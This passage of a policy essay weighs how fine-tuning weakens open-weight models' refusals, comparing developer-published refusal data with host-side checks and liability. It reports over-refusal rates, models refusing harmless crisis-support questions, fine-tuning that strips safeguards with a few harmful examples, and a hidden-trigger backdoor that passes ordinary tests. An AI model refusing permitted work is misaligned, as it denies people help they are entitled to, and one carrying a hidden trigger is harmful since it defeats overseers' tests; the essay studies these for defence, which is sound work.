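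The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the models differ in size and training, and the team didn't try English refusals on Manacá. It does show that a model can write fluent Portuguese and refuse almost nothing. A Brazilian school that mixed in an American developer's English dataset would have to test the fine-tuned model in Portuguese before relying on it.

The form of the data also mattered. The team first tried preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. In one attempt, the training scores became almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful test prompts. The team then trained the model directly on the text of refusals, which worked.

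The safety training also needed the right share of general examples. An early version had only 10.6% and refused half of the harmless test prompts. In a controlled series, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the general share rose from 10% to 50%, then went up to 11.8% at 60%. That last rise is two extra refusals out of 34 test prompts and could be chance. The team also had to add examples about helping a friend in crisis, because the model kept refusing such questions, which pupils might well ask a tutoring chatbot. The final version refused 9.2% of a larger set of 184 harmless prompts.

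No general dataset can cover everything a customer's own data might disturb. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then applied this advice where it was wrong, such as to what an app should do with its users' personal data. The share of bad answers to such questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, although the models did about as well as before on general safety tests.

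Bakman and colleagues found that mixing in general safety data, including Bianchi's dataset, didn't reliably help, even when it outnumbered the training examples four to one. Adding examples of good answers about personal data did solve the problem. The researchers wrote their training data to provoke the effect, so ordinary customers may see less of it, but the researchers also found it with Dolly, a widely used public dataset. The customer knows what the chatbot is for, and so can write the personal-data examples better than the developer can. The developer could help by providing instructions and a few templates.

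### What the developer's own data would add

A developer's refusal data is likely to match the model's existing policy and tone, since the model learned both from that data. The developer also knows where the examples came from and which borderline requests it meant the model to answer. It is harder to show that these advantages improve protection.

Fang and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison. They fine-tuned four models on five tasks with 10% safety data, but they could get the developer's original examples only for Olmo 2, from Ai2. They also had each model write its own harmful requests and answer them, then used a filter model to find the unsafe answers and replaced them with refusals. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies on four safety tests.

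| Safety data | Olmo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Developer's original data | 0.60% | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Written by the model itself | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Olmo 2's original safety data kept the model safer than either public dataset did, and both public datasets left it less safe than using no safety data. But fine-tuning had barely harmed Olmo 2's safety, so the original data had less than one percentage point to recover. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how Meta's data would affect Llama, which lost more safety.

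The last row weakens the case for requiring developers to publish their refusal data, because users don't need the original if a model can write a good substitute for its own. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with data made by the same method. With random selection and a 1% share, Llama's unsafe rate was 12.0%, worse than with Aegis, and Mistral's was 53.7%. The smaller share may explain part of the difference. In Fang and colleagues' tests, mixing also lowered Mistral's accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task from 82.4% to 73.1%, although most other losses were under one percentage point.

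Matching the model's tone has also had mixed results. It seems to help when the original data is poor but hurt when the data is good. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama rewrite the replies in its own words, the unsafe rate fell from 59.2% to 21.5% with BeaverTails but rose from 7.5% to 12.2% with Aegis.

The developer's knowledge of its own intentions is harder to replace. Before Fang and colleagues corrected the unsafe answers, the data Llama wrote for itself was almost useless, with an unsafe rate of 5.99%. They relied on a filter model for the correction, and it may not classify answers as unsafe in the same cases Meta would. Someone outside the company can only guess whether Meta meant Llama to answer a novelist's question about a murder scene. A few hundred reference examples from Meta would settle many such cases. They could also serve as a test after fine-tuning, if the user kept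 them out of the training data.

### Objections to publishing it

Refusal data helps only people who choose to use it. A licence that required mixing it in might not help much, because someone could comply and still train in harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful and safety examples together and got a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their ordinary test, but 63.3% when the prompts contained a hidden trigger. So refusal data doesn't protect against malicious users, and nobody should count on it to do so when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Many people would still be willing to use it, including nearly everyone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident. But many of them don't know they have a problem, so default settings in training software or on hosting services matter more than a file on a download page.

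Refusal data also becomes outdated. If the most useful examples are the ones a model currently gets wrong, as DataRx suggests, a dataset that suits one model may do little for its successor. The dataset will still suit the 'original model, whose released weights don't change, but it won't cover new drugs, scams and jailbreaks. A developer can publish new examples for those, though a customer who has already finished fine-tuning would have to repeat it to benefit.

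Some people object that the data spreads the developer's values. The technique works for any kind of refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes models trained to refuse political prompts, one of which refused 83% of them. Adding paired harmless examples cut unwanted refusals near the boundary by about 50 points, while wanted refusals fell by 3 to 4. A government could use the same method to produce a model that avoids one forbidden subject and is otherwise helpful. However, the developer's values are already in the weights. Publishing the data lets people see those values, argue about them and delete the examples they reject, which they can't do with a secret training set.

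The remaining objection is that publication may reveal where the safeguards are weak. Hsiung and colleagues make the most specific version of this argument. They trained models to refuse, using examples either very similar to or very different from the later fine-tuning data. Similarity generally made the refusals more fragile, by up to 10.33 percentage points. They conclude that developers should keep their refusal data confidential, because an attacker who had it could construct fine-tuning data to resemble it.

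For open weights this seems a weak reason for secrecy. Hsiung and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had seen the data, and anyone with the weights can already remove most refusals by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. The amount of refusal data often mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the smaller model trained on all 7,774 refusals gave harmful replies 32.3% of the time, versus 39.7% for the one trained on the 5,000 least similar. Anyone can also find a downloaded model's gaps by asking it questions. The finding concerns the data that first taught the model to refuse, so a cautious developer could keep that data private and write new examples for publication, though they would match the originals less closely.

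The requests can be hazardous too. Qi and colleagues withheld their harmful prompts because some of them led modified models to produce what looked like real links to malicious websites. A mixing dataset contains refusals instead of harmful answers, which makes it much less useful to a criminal, but a detailed list of questions about pathogens could still give someone useful leads. A developer could leave out the most dangerous subjects, since the tutoring company needs examples about self-harm and bullying far more than examples about nerve agents.

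### Cost and reversibility

Mixing takes the user little compute. Training on all 2,400 examples from Less is Safer took about one hour on a single Nvidia H20 chip. The developer has to write, check and test the examples, but Bianchi and colleagues built a first version from 2,000 existing questions and machine-written replies. A multilingual set with good lookalikes would take more work, though the developer would have already done some of it when training the model.

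The drawbacks of hardened weights affect everyone who downloads the model. The version of Llama protected with TAR lost much of its mathematical ability, and users could not opt out of that loss. A safety-mixing dataset affects only the people who use it, and they can change how much of it they mix in, edit the examples, or stop using it.

That freedom also makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose a sexual-health charity mixes in a developer's examples and finds that its chatbot now refuses to discuss contraception. The charity can delete the examples responsible, add helpful answers of its own and fine-tune the original model again. If hardened weights had caused the refusals, the charity would have to train against the hardening, and with SpecDef it couldn't train the model at all.

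## What hosts can do, and whether they are better placed

Refusal data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. A host could mix it into every customer's fine-tuning job by default. The host could also inspect the customer's data, test the finished model and close accounts that misuse the service. Hosts are therefore the main alternative to developers for taking responsibility for safeguards. Whether they can do so depends on how much of each job they see and control, and some have begun giving customers that control.

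### One job from start to finish

Suppose the tutoring company uploads its 10,000 lessons to a managed service, where the host runs the training. Before accepting the job, the host can find out who the customer is and what the chatbot is for. If it learns that children will use the chatbot, it has enough reason to apply stricter tests. But hosts may ask for much less. Fireworks AI, an American host, offers any account with a payment method 32 each of three kinds of high-end Nvidia chip, according to its product page *Fireworks Training*. Until 30 November 2026, customers could train one model free without giving a credit card.

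The host can then screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the check finds material above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. This would catch abusive messages that had slipped into the data, but it might also block a suicide-prevention charity from training on conversations that discuss self-harm for good reason.

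Next, the host can add safety examples. Because it has seen the lessons, it can match the examples to their language and age group, which a developer publishing one dataset for everyone can't do.

During training, the host can limit how far the model drifts from the original. A simple version minimises

L = L_task + β × D

where L_task is the loss on the lessons, D measures how much the model's predictions have changed, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested a variant that mainly protects the first few words of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the constraint, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

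The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. After training on chat summaries, the harmful rate was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were almost as good. On school mathematics, however, the constraint lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company selling maths lessons would notice that drop, so the host should let customers compare a constrained run with an ordinary one.

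After training, the host has both the original model and the new one, and can give them the same harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. Suppose it uses 300 prompts, each reply is 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1. Generating the replies from both models would cost 30 cents, and using another model to grade them might bring the total to a dollar. Microsoft runs a test of this kind on the finished model, using simulated conversations, and won't deploy it if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers can't change the threshold. Even a model that gives no harmful replies to 300 prompts could have a true failure rate of about 1%.

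If the chatbot fails, the host can repair it without repeating the training. Han and Takahashi's adapter more than made up for the average loss of safety in fine-tuned Llama models. It suits a host well because the host could compute it once for each base model and attach it to many customers' versions. The host would then have to repeat the over-refusal test and check that the chatbot can still teach.

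After launch, the host can filter prompts and replies, look for patterns of misuse and withdraw service, but only while the model runs on its machines. If the company downloads the weights, the host can no longer monitor how the model is used, although the model keeps any refusals that the training preserved.

### What six hosts offer

Everything above assumes that the host runs the training, but on some services the customer writes the training program, and the host supplies the chips and carries out the program's instructions.

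Fireworks AI used to offer both arrangements for ordinary fine-tuning. It no longer accepts new managed jobs of that kind and directs customers to its Training API, which lets them run their own training. With the API, the customer chooses the loss function, so the host can't simply add a penalty for drift. The data arrives in short-lived batches, and Fireworks AI stores no dataset file.

The table compares six services that fine-tune open-weight models or provide the means to do it.

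| Host | Who directs the training | Published rules and checks | Where the finished model goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | Customer | Use policy for the company's own models | Customer can download it |
| Together AI | Host or customer | Banned uses, possible monitoring, suspension | Customer can download it |
| Fireworks AI | Customer, for new jobs | Banned uses, suspension | Customer can download it |
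| Hugging Face | Customer | Content rules | Customer can download it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Host | Automated abuse detection, suspension | AWS-managed storage |
| Microsoft Foundry | Host | Data screening and model tests for some models, monitoring, suspension | Microsoft's service |

Microsoft has the most thorough checks, but it describes them for the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. According to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft also fine-tunes four open-weight models in preview, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B. Its privacy documentation refers more broadly to safety evaluations of fine-tuned models, and Microsoft records only whether each model is fit to deploy. It is less clear that a customised Llama gets the same checks as a customised GPT-4o.

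The same fine-tuning guide requires at least ten training examples and advises that so few won't noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of a model's tone or its knowledge of tax law, but Qi and colleagues showed that ten harmful examples can noticeably change whether a model refuses requests. A host therefore shouldn't exempt small fine-tuning jobs from its checks.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) monitors closed models more heavily than open ones. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when automated classifiers flag traffic to OpenAI's models, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but this does not apply to the open-weight gpt-oss models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except for some customers with a temporary exemption. One likely reason for the difference is that the developer of a closed model can make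 such monitoring a condition of sale, while AWS needs nobody's permission to serve gpt-oss. AWS can still suspend customers who break its rules or ignore its questions about their use.

Together AI's terms, updated in May 2026, allow it to monitor customers but don't commit it to doing so. They forbid material that is harmful to minors or encourages crime, and allow the company to suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm. Customers are responsible for complying with the licence of whichever model they use. Together AI's *Fine-tuning FAQs* lists two reasons why a job might be cancelled, too little money in the account and a wrong key for a progress-tracking tool, but doesn't mention failed safety checks. Fireworks AI has even wider discretion over accounts. A clause in its terms, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, allows suspension for any reason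 or none.

People mainly use Hugging Face to publish and download models. It also rents out machines, but customers run their own training code on them, so its influence lies mostly in deciding what may stay on the site. Removing a model makes it harder to find, but people who already have a copy keep it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, whether people download them or use them through Tinker, its training service. The policy forbids removing safeguards to do something else it prohibits. The tutoring company wouldn't break this rule, because it weakened its chatbot's refusals by accident. Anyone who builds a product on the models must also tell users about known material limitations. A company that found weak refusals when testing its chatbot would have something to disclose, but a company that hadn't tested it might not.

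Hosts can also receive models that somebody else has altered. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains how customers can bring a model fine-tuned elsewhere to Bedrock, and makes them responsible for complying with the model's licence. Microsoft lets customers import their own versions of popular open models, which Fireworks AI then runs. A check that covers only the host's own training jobs would miss these models. Testing every customised model before serving it would be safer, and would catch accidental damage wherever the training took place.

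### Why hosts look better placed

A developer releases one set of weights for everyone, so it must choose one level of protection for a primary school, a hospital and a security firm. A host can vary the protection by customer, requiring strong refusals for the school, letting the hospital discuss overdoses, and letting the security firm analyse an attack once the host has verified the firm's identity.

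Hosts can also update their safeguards after a model is released. If researchers discover that a common kind of training data weakens refusals, a host can start testing for it with the next job. A developer can't do this for weights it has already released. Hosts can also learn from their own mistakes, because they see which jobs failed and which customers complained.

The host can also fund safety measures from what it charges for the training that creates the risk, while the developer may earn nothing from a company that downloads its weights. If the tutoring company's job costs $100, adding 5% more training for the safety examples and a $1 test brings the bill to $106. Even if the host passes on the full $6, that is less than the customer would pay for an engineer to spend an hour on the problem.

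The strongest argument for giving hosts this duty may be that regulators can reach them. Fireworks AI is an American company with paying customers, and it trains models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These developers are Chinese, and American or European courts might struggle to enforce a duty against them. A rule for hosts would protect a school in Ohio that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen through such a service, whatever Alibaba did before release.

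Hosts may matter more as models grow. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model with a few billion weights at home, but few people own the machines needed for one with a trillion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker had added Kimi K2, an open-weight model of that size, when the service opened to the public in December 2025. Such services let a small firm adapt a model it couldn't run itself. Hosts therefore have some influence over who adapts the largest open models, as long as using a host remains much easier than renting bare machines.

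### Liability for hosts and deployers

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reaches a similar view of responsibility through a different argument. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can see what those people do. Gomes proposes leaving models open and controlling the hardware that runs them, backed by testing, public oversight and legal liability.

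When fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, Gomes would hold the deployer of the modified model liable under Europe's revised Product Liability Directive. Gomes would also hold platforms liable for hosting deployments that lack hardware attestation, and expects cloud providers, platforms and companies offering fine-tuning to face liability for foreseeable harm caused by missing or defective safeguards.

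In the tutoring case, the company would be the deployer. Liability would give it a good reason to ask for a test, but it might know the least of any party about what went wrong. It also couldn't easily pass the loss to its host. Together AI, for instance, generally limits what either side can recover from the other to the previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If the company had paid $2,000 for training and a family won $200,000 from it, the company could usually recover no more than $2,000. The contract doesn't bind the family, which might sue the host directly but would have to show that the host was legally responsible.

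In Gomes's scheme, liability for platforms has a weaker legal basis than liability for deployers. Gomes cites the directive for deployers but no law for platforms that host unattested deployments. Most chips in use today can't provide the full attestation Gomes has in mind, so a strict version of the rule would immediately cover nearly every host.

The hardware plan would also miss the small fine-tuning runs that remove safeguards, because it would require chips to produce signed records only for training runs above some amount of computing. Gomes criticises the EU's compute threshold for the same gap. Gomes also accepts that older chips would keep working outside the system for years.

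Gomes's warning about displacement applies to hosts as well as developers. If safety checks are slow or unreliable, customers will look for a service without them. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. But opening a banned website is much easier than setting up one's own training, so the survey is weak evidence of how many businesses would leave a host to avoid a one-dollar test. A host can keep most customers by making the test quick and not charging for failed jobs.

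### What hosts lack

The case for relying on hosts depends on their knowing which safeguards to protect. A host can measure whether a customer's version of Llama refuses less than the original, but like any outsider it can only guess which refusals Meta intended. If the customer's version answers a question about knives that the original refused, the change could be a lost safeguard or a welcome correction. Reference examples from Meta would help every host that offers the model tell the difference.

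Hosts also see less of the data than the argument suggests, especially in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts an answer several times and is rewarded for the better attempts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced this method for gpt-oss and Qwen models and described using a small set of prompts instead of a large training dataset. Fireworks AI says that fewer than 100 prompts are often enough, and it lets customers keep the program that assigns the rewards on their own machines. In that case, the host sees the prompts and the model's attempts, but not the rule the customer uses to judge them. Testing the finished model becomes more important, because the host can no longer tell from the uploaded data what the customer wants the model to learn.

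Even a host with the complete dataset can't rule out damage by inspecting examples one at a time, because examples that are harmless individually can together weaken a model's refusals.

Stricter screening would block more legitimate jobs. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would block 288 jobs, of which 198, more than two thirds, would be legitimate. The host could have people review the flagged jobs, but 288 reviews a month would cost far more than an automated test, and the charity with conversations about self-harm would still have to wait.

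Privacy also limits what hosts can monitor. The tutoring company has good reasons not to want strangers reading its pupils' work, and hosts compete to reassure such customers. Fireworks AI keeps no prompts or replies by default, and can encrypt stored training data with a key that the customer can revoke. Together AI's customers can turn off data storage. Some checks are still possible without storing customers' data. Microsoft doesn't keep training data for its safety evaluation and records only the verdict. But misuse that develops over several weeks is harder to investigate if the host hasn't kept the data.

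Competition may also reward hosts that check less. A customer whose job fails one host's checks can take the same data to another, which gains the sale. Fireworks AI advertises "no limits on how deep you train", a promise that appeals to honest and dishonest engineers alike. Some services go further and advertise a lack of refusals. In 2025 Venice, an AI service that promises privacy, launched Venice Uncensored, a model based on one from Mistral and altered to refuse as little as possible.

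A common legal duty would reduce the advantage of being lax, at least among hosts in the same market. It could cover a few easily verified steps, such as testing each customised model before serving it and telling the customer the result. It wouldn't stop people from renting bare machines. Together AI sells clusters of chips alongside its fine-tuning service, and a customer who rents one can run any training program on it. As far as protecting refusals is concerned, this is close to self-hosting, even though a company owns the hardware and knows who is paying.

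### Three kinds of user

Hosts are plainly better placed for some users than for others.

| User | Who can act | How well | At whose cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith hosted customer | The host, helped by the developer's refusal data | Well, if the host tests the model and repairs it before launch | The host at first, then customers through slightly higher prices |
| Bad-faith hosted customer | The host, until the customer downloads the model | Partly, since checks stop crude attempts but a skilled customer may pass them or go elsewhere | The host, and honest customers whose jobs fail by mistake |
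| Self-hosting user | The developer before release, then the user | Refusal data helps the willing, filtering delays the hostile, and current hardening adds little | The developer, and everyone who downloads a model that lost ability |

The host doesn't need a perfect filter to help the tutoring company, because the company isn't trying to deceive it. The host needs to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests and report the result plainly. A message such as "Your model now answers 30% of harmful requests, up from 2%" would be enough to make most companies that supply schools stop and ask for help. At present, customers of most of these services would have to arrange that test themselves.

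A customer acting in bad faith can study the host's checks and try again under another name. A finished model may also behave well in testing and badly later, like the one that Qi and colleagues trained with a hidden trigger. Keeping the model on the host's machines helps a lot because the host can watch what the model does in use and shut it down. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* describes this arrangement, in which AWS stores the customised model for the customer's account. But honest customers then can't move their model to another supplier or run it on a school's own server.

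A host could let customers download their models once it has confirmed their identity, and keep everyone else's models on its own machines. Stolen identities would sometimes defeat this check, but it would still give investigators a name to start from, which they don't have when somebody fine-tunes a model on their own hardware.

People who run a model on their own hardware have no host, so if hosts carried the whole burden, these users would have only the safeguards the developer put in the weights or published beside them. Some of these users are criminals, but others are hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company, or small schools running a free model on an old computer. Like the tutoring company, the hospitals and schools can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and they have nobody to run the test for them. A developer can help them by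 publishing a refusal dataset and a script that compares the model before and after fine-tuning. The best defence against the criminals is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training data.

### Developers that are also hosts

Some companies both develop open-weight models and host fine-tuning for them. Thinking Machines trains Inkling and fine-tunes it for customers through Tinker. Google and Alibaba also sell cloud services that let customers adapt the companies' open models. The objection that hosts don't know what the developer intended doesn't apply when a company fine-tunes its own model. The company could also add its original refusal examples to a customer's job without publishing them, which would address the concern that publication helps attackers.

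Such a company can also use hosting as a stage before release, as Thinking Machines proposes. As long as it withholds downloads during that stage, nobody can take the weights elsewhere, so it has nearly complete control over customisation. It can see which kinds of ordinary fine-tuning damage the model's refusals and fix the worst cases before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, people can also adapt them elsewhere. Tinker's customers can also use models from other developers, such as Kimi K2, for which Thinking Machines is in the same position as any other host.

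A company that both develops and hosts a model also has a reason to keep its refusal data private. If customers lose fewer safeguards when they fine-tune with the original developer than with a rival host, the developer can charge for the difference. Customers of the rival host, and people who use their own machines, would then get less protection from the same weights. Publishing a reference set would reduce the developer's advantage, but it would let other hosts test and repair the model properly.
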